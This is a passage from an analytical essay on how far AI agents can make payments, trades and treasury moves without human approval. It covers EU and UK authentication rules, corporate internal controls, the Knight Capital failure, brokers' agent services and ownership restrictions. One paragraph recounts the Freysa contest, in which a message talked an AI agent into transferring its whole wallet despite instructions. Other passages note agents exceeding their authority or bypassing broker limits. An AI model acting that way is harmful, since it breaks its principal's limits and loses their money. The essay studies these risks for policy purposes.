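| Merchant-initiated | Only if the household gave its mandate to the supermarket and the supermarket starts the payment |

Risk analysis may be unreliable for agents, at least until providers learn what their normal purchases look like. An agent running in a distant data centre could be mistaken for a thief using an unfamiliar device.

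A bigger problem with using fraud rates to decide how much freedom agents should have is that the rates count only unauthorised and fraudulent payments. If an agent orders fresh food while the household is on holiday, the payment is neither, because the agent had permission to buy the food and the supermarket is honest. Agents could make thousands of such mistakes without affecting a provider's fraud rate, so the provider could keep its €250 limit. If regulators want the exemption to reflect how well agents shop, they will need to measure unwanted purchases as well as fraud.

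### What Britain and the EU plan to do

Britain intends to replace its SCA rules. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) cites an earlier review which found that the technical standards had reduced fraud but caused "burdensome frictions". The government has committed to revoking the authentication regulations so that the FCA can write rules based more on outcomes. The government also asks whether agents require changes to the authentication rules. Its *Payments Forward Plan* schedules the FCA's consultations for 2027 and 2028, so the new rules probably won't arrive soon.

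The FCA hasn't yet proposed a rule on whether one authentication can cover a mandate. In March 2026 it said it would consider whether payments by agents required new regulation. Payment Expert (2026) calls this a notable step for a regulator that had preferred to apply existing rules to new technology. By October the FCA was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

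For now, companies have to make their own decisions. Albu reports that the FCA, in guidance published in November, asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and to work out what the customer has consented to and what liability they would take on. The FCA plans to bring companies and policymakers together in an "Agentic Policy Sprint". The law firm Pinsent Masons expects new rules on consent and authorisation for agents' purchases.

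The EU is closer to adopting a new law, the Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The Parliament had not yet voted at the start of December. In May, the chair of the responsible committee had said she would recommend accepting the text without amendments.

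If Berryman is right in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, the Council's position doesn't let shopping agents use the merchant-initiated route, so an independent agent would need SCA or an exemption for each order. The regulation would then close one way around SCA but also give large shops with standing mandates an advantage over independent agents that might find the customer a better price.

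## Internal controls on company payments

In the EU, businesses can skip strong customer authentication (SCA) for some payments they make through systems closed to consumers. They also have internal controls, their own procedures for preventing errors and theft. One of the most important is segregation of duties, which splits a payment process so that no single person or system can request, approve and record the same payment. American law requires public companies to maintain internal controls, and this could be one reason people stay involved in payments despite commercial pressure to remove human approval.

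### From purchase order to bank release

Suppose a factory's production manager requests 400 valves at $50 each, for a total of $20,000. Companies usually set approval limits by rank. In this factory a team leader can approve up to $5,000, a department head up to $50,000 and the finance director up to $500,000, so the request goes to the department head for approval. The purchasing department then sends the supplier a purchase order with the quantity and price.

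When the valves arrive, the warehouse counts only 380, but the supplier's invoice is still for $20,000. A clerk in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice, a check called three-way matching. The clerk finds that the factory owes only $19,000 and asks for a corrected invoice.

The clerk then enters the payment in the bank's online system. Under a control called dual release, a second employee must release the payment before any money moves. At the end of the month, an accountant who took no part in the purchase compares the bank statement with the company's records.

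An employee who could both add a supplier and release payments could invent a company and pay it. One who could both order goods and record their delivery could make the factory pay for valves that never arrived. When different employees handle these steps, a thief has to recruit or fool a colleague.

Employees can be easy to trick into making payments. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported on nine public companies that had lost nearly $100 million in total to emails from people posing as executives or suppliers. One company made 14 payments, worth more than $45 million in total, at the request of a fake executive. The companies had approval procedures, but some employees misunderstood or didn't follow them.

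### Which steps an agent can take over

An agent could do nearly every step of the factory's purchase, but the control fails if the same agent does steps that are meant to check each other.

| Step | Who usually does it | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Request the valves | Production manager | Request them when stock runs low |
| Approve the purchase | Department head | Approve small orders that someone else requested |
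| Add the supplier's bank details | Supplier-records clerk | Collect the details, while a person confirms them by phone |
| Record the delivery | Warehouse staff | Read the delivery note, but not count the valves |
| Match the three documents | Accounts payable clerk | Match them and query any differences |
| Enter the payment | Accounts payable clerk | Enter it, if the agent can't also release it |
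| Release the payment | Finance manager | Release it within a mandate, if the agent did none of the earlier steps |
| Check the bank statement | Another accountant | Check it, if the agent handled none of the payments |

Ordinary accounting software has matched invoices for decades. An agent is more useful when the documents are messy, for example if a supplier describes a valve in words but the purchase order gives only a product code.

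Many American companies assess their controls using a framework from COSO, a body sponsored by five accounting and finance associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) lists matching supplier invoices to purchase orders as an example of work for AI. It also describes an account-reconciling agent that records a match by itself only if its confidence is above a tested threshold and the match breaks no company policy. People review the rest, and more than one person must approve any change to the threshold.

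A company could give each step to a different agent, but that restores the control only if the agents make different mistakes. If two independent checks each miss 10% of false invoices, only 1% get past both. But two agents built on the same model, like Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and its AI manager, might miss the same invoices, and then close to 10% would still get through.

Someone who can change both agents' instructions effectively holds both jobs. COSO therefore advises companies to separate the people who configure an AI system from those who approve or review its output. It also recommends treating prompts like other controlled settings, with approval for each change and a record of earlier versions. It warns that agents that assign work can accidentally create conflicts, for example by asking a manager to approve their own purchase request.

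Approval limits based on rank can fail when an agent places the orders or makes the payments. If an agent uses the finance director's login, it inherits a $500,000 limit that nobody chose for it. An agent that reorders valves whenever stock runs low might also place five orders of $4,000, each within the team leader's limit, when a single $20,000 order would have gone to the department head for approval. A monthly cap for each supplier would catch these smaller orders.

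Dual release may protect individual payments less than it seems to. Companies often pay suppliers in batches, so a finance manager might release 300 payments worth $2.4 million with one click. If the manager looks only at the total, individual payments are already being approved without being checked. An agent could improve on this by picking out the ten payments that differ most from each supplier's usual bills and showing the manager the documents behind them.

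### What American law requires

Section 13 of the Securities Exchange Act, as set out in the Federal Reserve's *Periodical and Other Reports*, requires public companies to have accounting controls. The controls must give reasonable assurance that transactions and access to company assets follow "management's general or specific authorization". Congress added these requirements in 1977, after learning that companies had used hidden funds to pay bribes.

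Specific authorisation covers one transaction, such as the department head's approval of the valves, while general authorisation covers every transaction that meets set conditions. A traditional example of general authorisation is an automatic reorder point, where a company buys more of a part whenever stock falls below a certain level. Because management has approved the rule, nobody has to approve each order.

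An agent's mandate can work the same way. Management could authorise an agent to pay every invoice under $10,000 that matches an approved order and a delivery record. Ashfords' hypothetical invoice-paying agent could therefore comply with this part of the law. The Act defines reasonable assurance as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in their own affairs. This standard gives management a lot of discretion, but a prudent official would probably want to know how often the agent makes mistakes before letting it pay bills.

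The company must also keep to the terms it sets. In 2023 the SEC fined the cable company Charter Communications $25 million over its share buybacks. JD Supra's *Called to Account* explains that the board had authorised buybacks only under trading plans that complied with an SEC rule. The SEC found that the company had no adequate way of checking whether its plans complied. A company that kept paying invoices outside its AI agent's mandate could face a similar complaint.

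Lawyers dispute how far this provision reaches. Financier Worldwide's *The SEC’s ‘Swiss Army statute’* argues that the SEC has applied it to matters beyond accounting without much support in the statute or its history. Two of the SEC's five commissioners raised a similar objection in the Charter case. But a narrower reading would probably still cover payments to suppliers, since paying a supplier is plainly a transaction.

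The Act also prohibits anyone from knowingly circumventing a company's accounting controls. An employee who gave one agent both bank logins to avoid waiting for a colleague might break that rule.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Management assessment of internal controls*, requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. Unless the company is exempt, its outside auditor must also report on that assessment, a step called auditor attestation.

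Neither law requires a person to approve each payment. Section 404 mainly covers errors large enough to mislead investors. At a company with $400 million in annual profit, one wrong $20,000 payment wouldn't be large enough. But auditors would care about an agent that handled $1 billion of supplier payments a year, even if each payment was small.

### How the rules apply to AI

COSO distinguishes between relying on an AI system and using it as an aid. A manager who approves a set of matches after seeing only the AI's output is relying on it. The company should then document the prompt, settings and model version, explain how it chooses samples for checking, and keep enough evidence for an auditor to test the control. If an employee repeats the matching for all the items or a sample, the company may need less evidence about the AI.

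This lets a company replace some human review with testing and records. But the testing could slow companies down, because they may have to repeat it whenever the model changes. A company that switched models every three months would have to show four times a year that its invoice agent still worked.

COSO's advice on AI isn't binding. KPMG's *COSO releases Gen AI roadmap* (2026) distinguishes COSO's formal frameworks, which set authoritative expectations, from guidance like this on how to apply them. Auditors follow standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB's current standard on internal control dates from 2007, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The standard requires auditors to test whether controls are well designed and work in practice, including controls that use AI. But it predates AI agents and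 doesn't specify how many errors an agent may make before its control has failed.

### Fewer companies need an auditor's report

Auditor attestation costs money, and since 2010 Congress and the SEC have repeatedly exempted companies from it. The exemptions depend partly on public float, the value of the shares that outside investors hold.

| Year | Who acted | Companies exempted |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Congress | Public float under $75 million |
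| 2012 | Congress | Newly public companies with revenue under $1 billion (now $1.235 billion), for up to five years |
| 2020 | SEC | Revenue under $100 million and public float under $700 million |
| 2026 (proposed) | SEC | Public float under $2 billion, and all newly public companies for at least five years |

The 2010 exemption made a series of delays permanent, so the smallest companies never had to comply. When the SEC (2020) exempted low-revenue companies, it still required them to maintain and assess their controls. The SEC's proposed *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would keep that requirement. Auditors would still have to understand an exempt company's controls when they audited its accounts, but they wouldn't have to give an opinion on them. The proposal was still pending at the end of October.

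About 27% of companies that report to the SEC would become exempt from needing an auditor's report. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* explains that the SEC's lightest reporting category would grow from 52% of companies to 81%. Those companies account for only about 6.5% of total public float, so the companies that hold most of investors' money would still need the report.

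The SEC can attempt such a large change by itself because the 2010 law exempts any company that isn't an "accelerated filer" or "large accelerated filer", and it takes those definitions from an SEC rule, so changing the rule changes who is exempt. In a letter to the SEC, the law professor George Georgiev (2026) supports simpler categories but doubts that Congress gave the agency authority to exempt the vast majority of public companies. He adds that Congress meant lighter rules for newly public companies to be temporary, while the proposal would make them permanent for companies that stay below the new threshold.

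Other checks are under pressure too. Cohn (2026) reports in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* that a New York Stock Exchange proposal would give newly listed companies up to five years to set up an internal audit department. The Institute of Internal Auditors, whose members work in such departments, wants the SEC to reject it.

This history fits the premise that those who gain from weakening a rule can do so. Since 2010, each of these changes to attestation has exempted more companies. For companies with substantial revenue, the proposal would raise the threshold from $75 million to $2 billion, about 27 times as much, while prices have less than doubled since the rule took effect in 2004. The changes came about because companies complained about audit costs and officials wanted more of them to list their shares, and had little to do with agents. The duty to have controls has survived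 throughout, but the outside check on whether companies comply has weakened.

### Whether the auditor's report makes a difference

If attestation does little to improve controls, losing it matters less. The cost of attestation is easier to measure than its benefit. In a sample of 98 companies that lost their exemption from the requirement, the GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change.

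Some comparisons suggest that exempt companies have weaker controls. The GAO reviewed 100 cases in which companies had to correct their published accounts. Management reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses at 73% of the exempt companies and 59% of the others. But exempt companies are usually smaller and often younger, so they might have weaker controls even with an auditor's report. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016 suggest that age matters. Each year, 4% of companies in the newly public category made major corrections, compared with 2.5% of other exempt companies and 2.7% of medium-sized companies that needed attestation.

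The 2020 exemption allows a better comparison, because some companies stopped needing attestation while similar ones still needed it. In a 2024 working paper that the SEC discusses, McCallen and colleagues found no significant difference afterwards between the two groups in the weaknesses they reported or the quality of their accounts.

Even this result may not apply to the companies the SEC now wants to exempt. The 2020 exemption covered companies with little revenue, such as biotechnology firms without a product to sell, and they probably pay fewer suppliers than a company worth $1.5 billion. Companies may also report fewer weaknesses because auditors aren't testing for them. An earlier SEC staff study found that auditors' tests had generally uncovered weaknesses that management hadn't disclosed.

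Auditors also often miss weak controls. The GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that had to correct their accounts. Auditors had previously warned about the controls at 34% of these companies and approved the controls at the other 66%.

The SEC estimates that under 6% of companies exempt from attestation paid for it voluntarily in 2024, although it cautions that companies may not consider benefits to others, such as greater investor confidence, when they decide. Companies have a stronger reason to keep human approval of payments voluntarily, because they lose their own money when they pay a false invoice.

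These studies measure the accuracy of accounts, which is only loosely related to whether payments are correct. A company that pays $20,000 to the wrong supplier and records the payment accurately may have nothing to correct in its accounts. A more useful study would compare duplicate and misdirected payments at companies before and after they stopped getting the auditor's report. Recovery auditors, who search company records for overpayments in return for a share of the money recovered, may already have the data.

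### How many companies let agents pay

There seems to be no reliable count of companies that let AI agents release payments without human approval. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 59% of finance leaders said their departments used AI, and automating accounts payable was one of the more common uses. But that could mean reading invoices or suggesting matches, which don't move money.

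Surveys from companies that sell accounts payable software deserve more caution. These vendors benefit if buyers think their own competitors have already adopted AI. A survey that asks about "using AI" can also count a company whose software only reads the date on an invoice, so the results shouldn't be used to estimate how many companies let agents make payments.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) proposes that a company's treasury department keep control of the cash and give agents limited permission to spend it. Software would check the agent's identity, the payee, the purpose and the amount before choosing how to pay, perhaps by virtual card or bank transfer. This would prevent the agent from accessing the main bank account, but it wouldn't by itself require a person to approve the payment.

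A better survey would measure what share of payments, by number and by value, went out without human review. It would also separate agents from older software, since many companies have long automatically paid invoices that match their purchase orders. If 70% of a company's invoices already went through without human review, giving the same work to an agent wouldn't remove any human approval. The more important change would be letting the agent settle the other 30%, where the documents don't match or the supplier is new.

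### Companies outside these rules

The Exchange Act and section 404 cover roughly 6,000 companies. The United States has more than six million businesses with employees, and most have no comparable legal duty to document their controls or separate their staff's work. In a small company, one bookkeeper may add suppliers, enter payments and check the bank statement. If an agent took over all three jobs, the company would have no more segregation of duties than before.

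Banks can still give small companies a reason to separate duties. In 2010 thieves used a stolen login to send $440,000 to Cyprus from the account of Choice Escrow, a property-settlement company in Missouri. The company's bank had offered dual release, which requires a second person to approve each payment, but the company had declined, partly because it often had only one suitable employee in the office. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the company, not the bank, had to bear the loss.

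An agent might help with that staffing problem. It could enter the payments with a login that can't release them, and the employee could check and release each one. Entering and releasing payments would then be separate steps even with only one person in the office, as long as the employee didn't also give the agent the login that releases them.

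## Trading and treasury authority

An agent with authority over assets, such as the power to trade its principal's shares, can lose far more than the value of its first order. By contrast, a factory that pays for valves it never receives loses at most the price of the valves.

### Why trading is riskier than shopping

Suppose an agent sells 100 shares short at $50, meaning it borrows them and sells them for $5,000 to profit if it can buy them back for less. If the price rises to $150, buying them back costs $15,000 and the principal loses $10,000. A cap of $5,000 per order would have allowed the original sale. The loss also grows as the price rises, even if the agent does nothing, whereas a shopping agent has to buy something to lose money.

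Small trading costs can add up too. An agent that trades its whole $1,000 balance 50 times a day, at a cost of 0.1% per trade, will lose about 5% in a day and 63% in 20 trading days. No single trade costs more than a dollar, so a person approving each one would see little reason to refuse. An automatic limit on daily losses would work better.

Waiting for approval also costs more in some kinds of trading. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied price gaps between two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. A trader could profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the other. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011. Nobody can read an approval request in that time, so a trader who had to wait for approval would lose the whole profit.

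### How people stopped handling each order

For most of the twentieth century, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange matched buyers with sellers. In 2000 the exchange began automatically executing orders of up to 1,099 shares, and in 2006 it raised the limit to one million. Electronic markets were taking its business, and a new federal rule protected a market's prices only if traders could get them immediately and automatically.

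According to the SEC, the exchange's average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Its share of trading in its own listed companies still fell from 79% to 25%. Speed was only one cause, but an exchange that continued to have people handle every trade would probably have lost even more.

Investors had already decided to buy or sell before their orders reached the floor, so the people there weren't approving trades for them. Investors gave up approving individual orders when they began using algorithms to carry out large trades. A fund that wants 500,000 shares can give the whole order to an algorithm, which splits it into thousands of smaller ones to avoid pushing up the price. A trader approves the total, and the software chooses the timing and size of each smaller order, an arrangement much like a mandate.

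Automated trading supports the premises that human approval can cost more than it saves and that firms must drop it when their rivals do. It is weaker evidence about legal limits, because no general law required a person to approve each order.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003.

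Power Peg split customers' orders into smaller ones and stopped when the full order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares traded, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight began installing new software on eight servers. The software reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the installation.

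When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working count, Power Peg kept trading after it had filled the orders. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

Having a person approve the customers' orders wouldn't have helped, because all 212 were genuine. One person could have approved them in under half an hour at eight seconds each, the time Yan's participants took per action. Approving the 4 million trades at the same speed would have taken about a year without a break.

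People had chances to notice the fault. Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but staff didn't usually read such messages when they arrived. Senior employees then saw large positions building up on a monitoring screen that was delayed and didn't show the limits. While trying to fix the problem, engineers removed the new software from the seven working servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

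Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected it to the system that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic cut-off at the limit could have stopped the trading almost at once.

### Limits that machines enforce

American law already required a cut-off of this kind. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) sets out the market access rule, which covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so. Their systems must block orders that appear erroneous or would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Each year the broker must review its controls and its chief executive must certify them. According to the SEC's *Rule 15c3-5*, the rule effectively ended "naked" access, in which customers' orders reached an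 exchange without passing through a broker's checks.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was about 38 times as large, so it probably gave other brokers a stronger reason than the penalty did to connect their limits.

The EU has imposed similar duties since January 2018. A firm must test a trading algorithm before using it and before any substantial update, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its release. The firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once, and its monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds of a problem. People therefore still approve the software, but not its individual trades.

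Both sets of rules made the firm responsible for its software and required automatic limits, but neither brought back human approval of each order. The American rule has lasted for 16 years in an industry that spends heavily on speed. It still had its own section in the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. The rule's survival is evidence against the claim that competition wears down limits however lawmakers word them.

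The limit may have lasted because it slows trading very little and puts no broker far behind its competitors. An automatic check can take millionths of a second, and every broker has to run one. A rule requiring human approval would have ended most high-speed trading, so traders would have had much more to gain by getting rid of it.

### Brokerages that let agents in

Ordinary investors can now connect a general-purpose agent to a brokerage account. Inskip (2026) found in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* that seven of the 14 brokers she tests run their own agent connections, all launched in 2026. She included only brokers whose connections don't let the agent withdraw money.

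| Broker and service | Must the customer approve each order? | Main limit on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| TradeStation | Yes | The account's existing permissions |
| Interactive Brokers, standard | Yes | The agent can only draft orders |
| Interactive Brokers, Autonomous Trading | No | A separate, cash-only part of the account |
| Webull, hosted connection | Yes, since September | Caps and a list of permitted investments |
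| Webull, local connection | No | $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order by default |
| Robinhood, outside agents | Only if the customer turns approval on | A separate account |
| tastytrade | No | A $50,000 cap on buying power by default |
| Public, automated strategies | No, only the strategy | No cap the customer can set |

The tastytrade service has a confirmation step that an agent can complete without a person. Before submitting an order, the agent must run a trial of that exact order and obtain a token that lasts 60 seconds. The token proves that the order hasn't changed since the trial.

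These brokers are a closer test than ChatGPT Wallet of whether rivals must follow, because they sell similar services to similar customers. In May, Robinhood (2026) let outside agents trade from a separate account holding only money the customer had deposited for them. In June, Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* placed Interactive Brokers at the cautious end of the market because its customers had to approve every order an agent drafted. On 21 October, less than five months after Robinhood's launch, Interactive Brokers (2026) began letting agents trade without customers approving each order.

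That looks like a cautious company following a bolder one, though Interactive Brokers may have planned the change anyway. But Webull started requiring confirmation on its hosted connection in September. Robinhood has also added an approval setting, which is on by default for its built-in agents and off by default for outside ones. Inskip ranked Interactive Brokers first partly because of its confirmation step, so requiring approval can still attract customers.

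Interactive Brokers replaced approval with other limits. According to its *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*, the agent trades only with cash the customer has transferred to it, can't borrow or sell short, and submits orders at a reduced speed. The company still describes the service as planned for eligible clients in four countries, including the US.

Customers must also approve at least ten trades drafted by AI, each worth $100 or more, over two weeks. This gives them some practice, but an agent that got 5% of trades wrong would still have about a 60% chance of getting ten right in a row.

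Few Robinhood customers have tried agentic trading so far, though the number is growing rapidly. The Information reports that Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July. By late September, more than 150,000 customers, or about 0.5% of the total, had opened one, according to Robinhood (2026).

### Company cash and crypto wallets

Speed is worth much less when a company moves its spare cash. Suppose an agent finds an account that pays half a percentage point more interest on $10 million. The transfer would earn an extra $50,000 a year, or about $137 a day. If a manager spends five minutes checking it and approves it the next morning, approval costs about $142 ($137 in lost interest and $5 of the manager's time), which is far less than a single mistake could cost.

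When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, many companies with cash there feared they wouldn't be able to pay their staff. Their fear eased when the government guaranteed the deposits. An agent that looked only for the highest interest rate might put too much of a company's cash in a weak bank. Software could limit the share of cash at any one bank, and a person could approve each new bank.

Companies have long used software to move surplus cash between approved accounts at the end of each day. An agent could also compare banks, forecast bills and choose investments. Services for individuals already combine some of these tasks. *Public.com Launches AI Investing Agents* describes agents introduced in March 2026 that manage both cash and trades.

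A company can therefore automate transfers between approved accounts and lose little money by still requiring human approval for new banks or investments. Competition should give companies less reason to drop approval in treasury work than in high-speed trading, unless managers receive so many requests that they stop reading them.

Cryptocurrency wallets have fewer outside controls. An agent that holds the private key can trade without a broker, so no broker checks its orders under the market access rule. In November 2024 the developers of an agent called Freysa gave it a wallet and told it never to release the money. People paid to send it messages, and the sender of the 482nd persuaded it to transfer the whole balance, worth about $47,000. A limit in the wallet's software could have blocked the transfer whatever anyone said to the agent. The contest invited attacks, so it is weak evidence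 of how often they would succeed elsewhere.

### What live trading has shown

In Alpha Arena, a contest in October and November 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, which are contracts whose value follows the price of a cryptocurrency. The models could bet more than their balances. No person approved the trades. After 17 days, Qwen3 Max had gained about 22% and DeepSeek about 5%. The other four had lost between 31% and 63%, with GPT-5 losing the most. Together, the six models had lost about 28% of their money.

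Newer models may trade better, but a contest this short couldn't show which model was most skilful. Each model had one run in one market, and a few large bets could decide its result. Suppose an agent's skill let it beat the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with yearly results typically varying by 20 points around that average. Distinguishing that skill from luck at the usual statistical standard would take about 64 years of trading.

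A few months of profit are not a good reason for an investor to let an agent trade without approval. It is much easier to check whether the agent followed instructions, such as avoiding tobacco shares or keeping a tenth of the account in cash, than to tell from its returns whether it trades well.

### Where the precedent breaks down

Knight's software had the narrow task of dividing up orders, so Knight could have compared the number of shares ordered with the number traded. When someone tells an agent to invest in promising robotics companies, there is no equally definite figure to check its trades against. The agent may also read news, company reports and websites, where fraudsters can plant false information.

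Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) reports that FINRA considers agents different from traditional automation because they can plan and act without predefined rules. FINRA warns that agents may exceed their authority and, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI*, that general-purpose agents may lack the expertise for complex financial work.

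Unlike most retail customers, a trading firm also has staff to test and watch its algorithms. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that the company doesn't control, supervise, monitor or audit customers' outside agents, and that customers assume all the risk of their orders. The market access rule still covers those orders, but its main purpose is to protect the broker and the market. An agent could lose all the money in a $5,000 account through ordinary-sized trades without reaching any of the broker's limits.

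FINRA appears more cautious about agents that brokers use themselves. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA's suggested safeguards include keeping agents out of trading and payment systems. A customer's agent may therefore have trading powers that FINRA suggests brokers withhold from their own agents. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that in June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman for his views on agentic trading and raised concerns about brokers' responsibilities and AI developers' accountability.

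Shutting an agent down may also be harder for a customer than for a firm that follows the EU's rules. At Interactive Brokers, a customer who revokes an agent's access must still cancel any pending orders separately.

Limits on individual accounts also do little to prevent harm when many agents make the same mistake. If a tenth of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts each sold $2,000 of one small company's shares, the sales would total $30 million. Each order might be within its account's limit, but together they could push the price down sharply. Knight's faulty trades made up more than half the volume in 37 stocks, and the prices of those stocks moved by over 10%.

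An agent can also avoid a broker's special controls by logging in as the customer through a web browser. Interactive Brokers warns that customers who link such an agent give it full control of the account "without any controls or limits". A law requiring brokers to cap agents' trades would also depend on whether brokers can tell an agent's login from a customer's.

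## Ownership restrictions that survived commercial pressure, and those that did not

A law could bar AI agents from owning or controlling assets, as American law already bars some people and companies from owning certain businesses. Foreign investors can't hold most of the votes in an American airline, and a supermarket chain generally can't own a bank. Companies have tried for decades to weaken these restrictions. If competition made ownership limits ineffective regardless of the law, the oldest ones should have little effect by now.

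An ownership restriction can also stay in force while outsiders run the business through contracts, so it matters whether the legal owners still make the decisions.

### Airlines

Congress first required Americans to own at least 51% of a US airline in 1926, according to GAO's *Issues Relating to Foreign Investment and Control of U.S. Airlines* (2003). In 1938 it raised the minimum to 75% of the voting stock, and that minimum still applies. The airline's president and at least two-thirds of its directors must also be US citizens.

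Struggling American airlines and the foreign airlines that might invest in them had the most to gain from a looser limit on foreign ownership. In a 1992 report, GAO described proposals that ranged from letting foreigners hold 35% of the votes to abolishing the limit. The Bush administration proposed raising it to 49% in 2003, but Congress didn't adopt the change. In 2006 the U.S. Department of Transportation proposed keeping the limit but letting foreign minority investors take part in an airline's commercial decisions. It withdrew the plan that December after opposition in Congress.

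The department also checks who runs the airline. According to GAO, Americans must make the day-to-day management decisions, however much foreigners have invested. Virgin America met the 25% limit on foreign votes, but in December 2006 the department provisionally refused it permission to fly because Britain's Virgin Group had too much influence over it. The airline had to change its agreements with Virgin Group and replace its chief executive to win approval in 2007.

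Control has therefore stayed fairly close to legal ownership. The department has relaxed its position somewhat on non-voting shares, and since 1991 it has let some foreign investors hold up to 49% of an airline's total equity.

Pressure on the limit has been weak in recent years. Airlines, unions and banks told GAO in 2019 that a higher limit would probably not change much. GAO's *U.S. Airlines* explains that profitable American airlines weren't looking for more capital and foreign investors hadn't shown much interest. Airlines can also get some of the benefits of a merger through alliances, in which they sell seats on each other's flights and, with the government's permission, sometimes set prices together. The failed proposals of 1992 to 2006 are better evidence of the rule's strength, because many airlines were losing money in those years and could have used foreign investment.

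### The Jones Act

The Jones Act of 1920 requires ships that carry cargo between US ports to be American-built, American-crewed and at least 75% American-owned. The National Law Review explains that the ownership test applies at every tier of ownership, so a foreign company can't qualify by owning the ship through an American subsidiary.

Oil refiners and other companies that pay for shipping would like to use cheaper foreign vessels. For most of the Jones Act's history, they got only short waivers during emergencies such as hurricanes. In March 2026, after the war with Iran pushed up fuel prices, the Trump administration waived the requirements for oil, gas, coal, fertiliser and some other goods for a planned 60 days. Schuler (2026) reports in *Jones Act Waiver Extended Another 90 Days* that the administration has extended the waiver three times, most recently to 14 February 2027, and that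 no earlier waiver lasted as long.

Many analysts think most of the savings from the Jones Act waiver went to refiners and commodity traders, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Extends Jones Act Waiver for Another 90 Days*. But the waiver also let American producers send liquefied petroleum gas by gas carrier to other American ports, which they couldn't do before because no ship that meets the Act's requirements can carry it in bulk.

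American shipowners and shipbuilders opposed the waiver. Adams & Reese, a law firm that represents maritime companies, says in *The Jones Act Waiver* that it organised a letter to Congress from more than 120 executives. In August the administration replaced the blanket waiver with voyage-by-voyage approval. Applicants must now give a national defence reason, and officials check whether an American ship is available. Figures in MarineLink's *White House to Extend Jones Act Shipping Waiver* (2026) suggest that this greatly reduced the number of waivers. Foreign ships received about 60 a month in the first five months and about 16 a month in the next three. Demand may also have fallen, but the administration made the change after complaints from the industry and lawmakers.

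Aaron Smith, who heads an association of American offshore shipping companies, told Schuler that "every exception gets sold as temporary". His members profit from the Jones Act, so he has a reason to fear that the waiver will become permanent. If the administration keeps renewing it after fuel prices return to normal, that would support his view.

### Banking and commerce

The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 generally prevents a company that owns a bank from also running ordinary businesses, such as shops or factories. Supporters fear that a retailer with a bank could refuse loans to its competitors or shift its losses onto insured deposits.

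The main exception is the industrial loan company, or industrial bank, a state-chartered lender that originally served factory workers. Congress exempted industrial banks from the Act in 1987. Large ones can't offer demand deposits, the usual legal form of a current account, but Goodwin's *FDIC Approves Deposit Insurance Applications for ILCs Proposing Specialty Business Models* (2026) notes that they can offer other accounts on which customers write cheques. The Bank Policy Institute (2025), which lobbies for large banks, calls industrial banks' products "functionally indistinguishable" from those of other banks.

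The average industrial bank had less than $45 million in assets in 1987, according to a letter from Senators Warren and Kim (2025). The average is now more than $10 billion. Industrial banks together hold $247.4 billion, only about 1% of the assets of all insured American banks.

Walmart applied to open an industrial bank in 2005. Banks and rival retailers objected, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which must approve insurance for any new bank's deposits, stopped considering such applications in 2006. Walmart gave up the next year. Today OnePay, a finance app in which Walmart owns a majority stake, offers accounts through a partner bank. This contract gives Walmart much of what it wanted, although the partner holds the deposits and must obey banking regulators.

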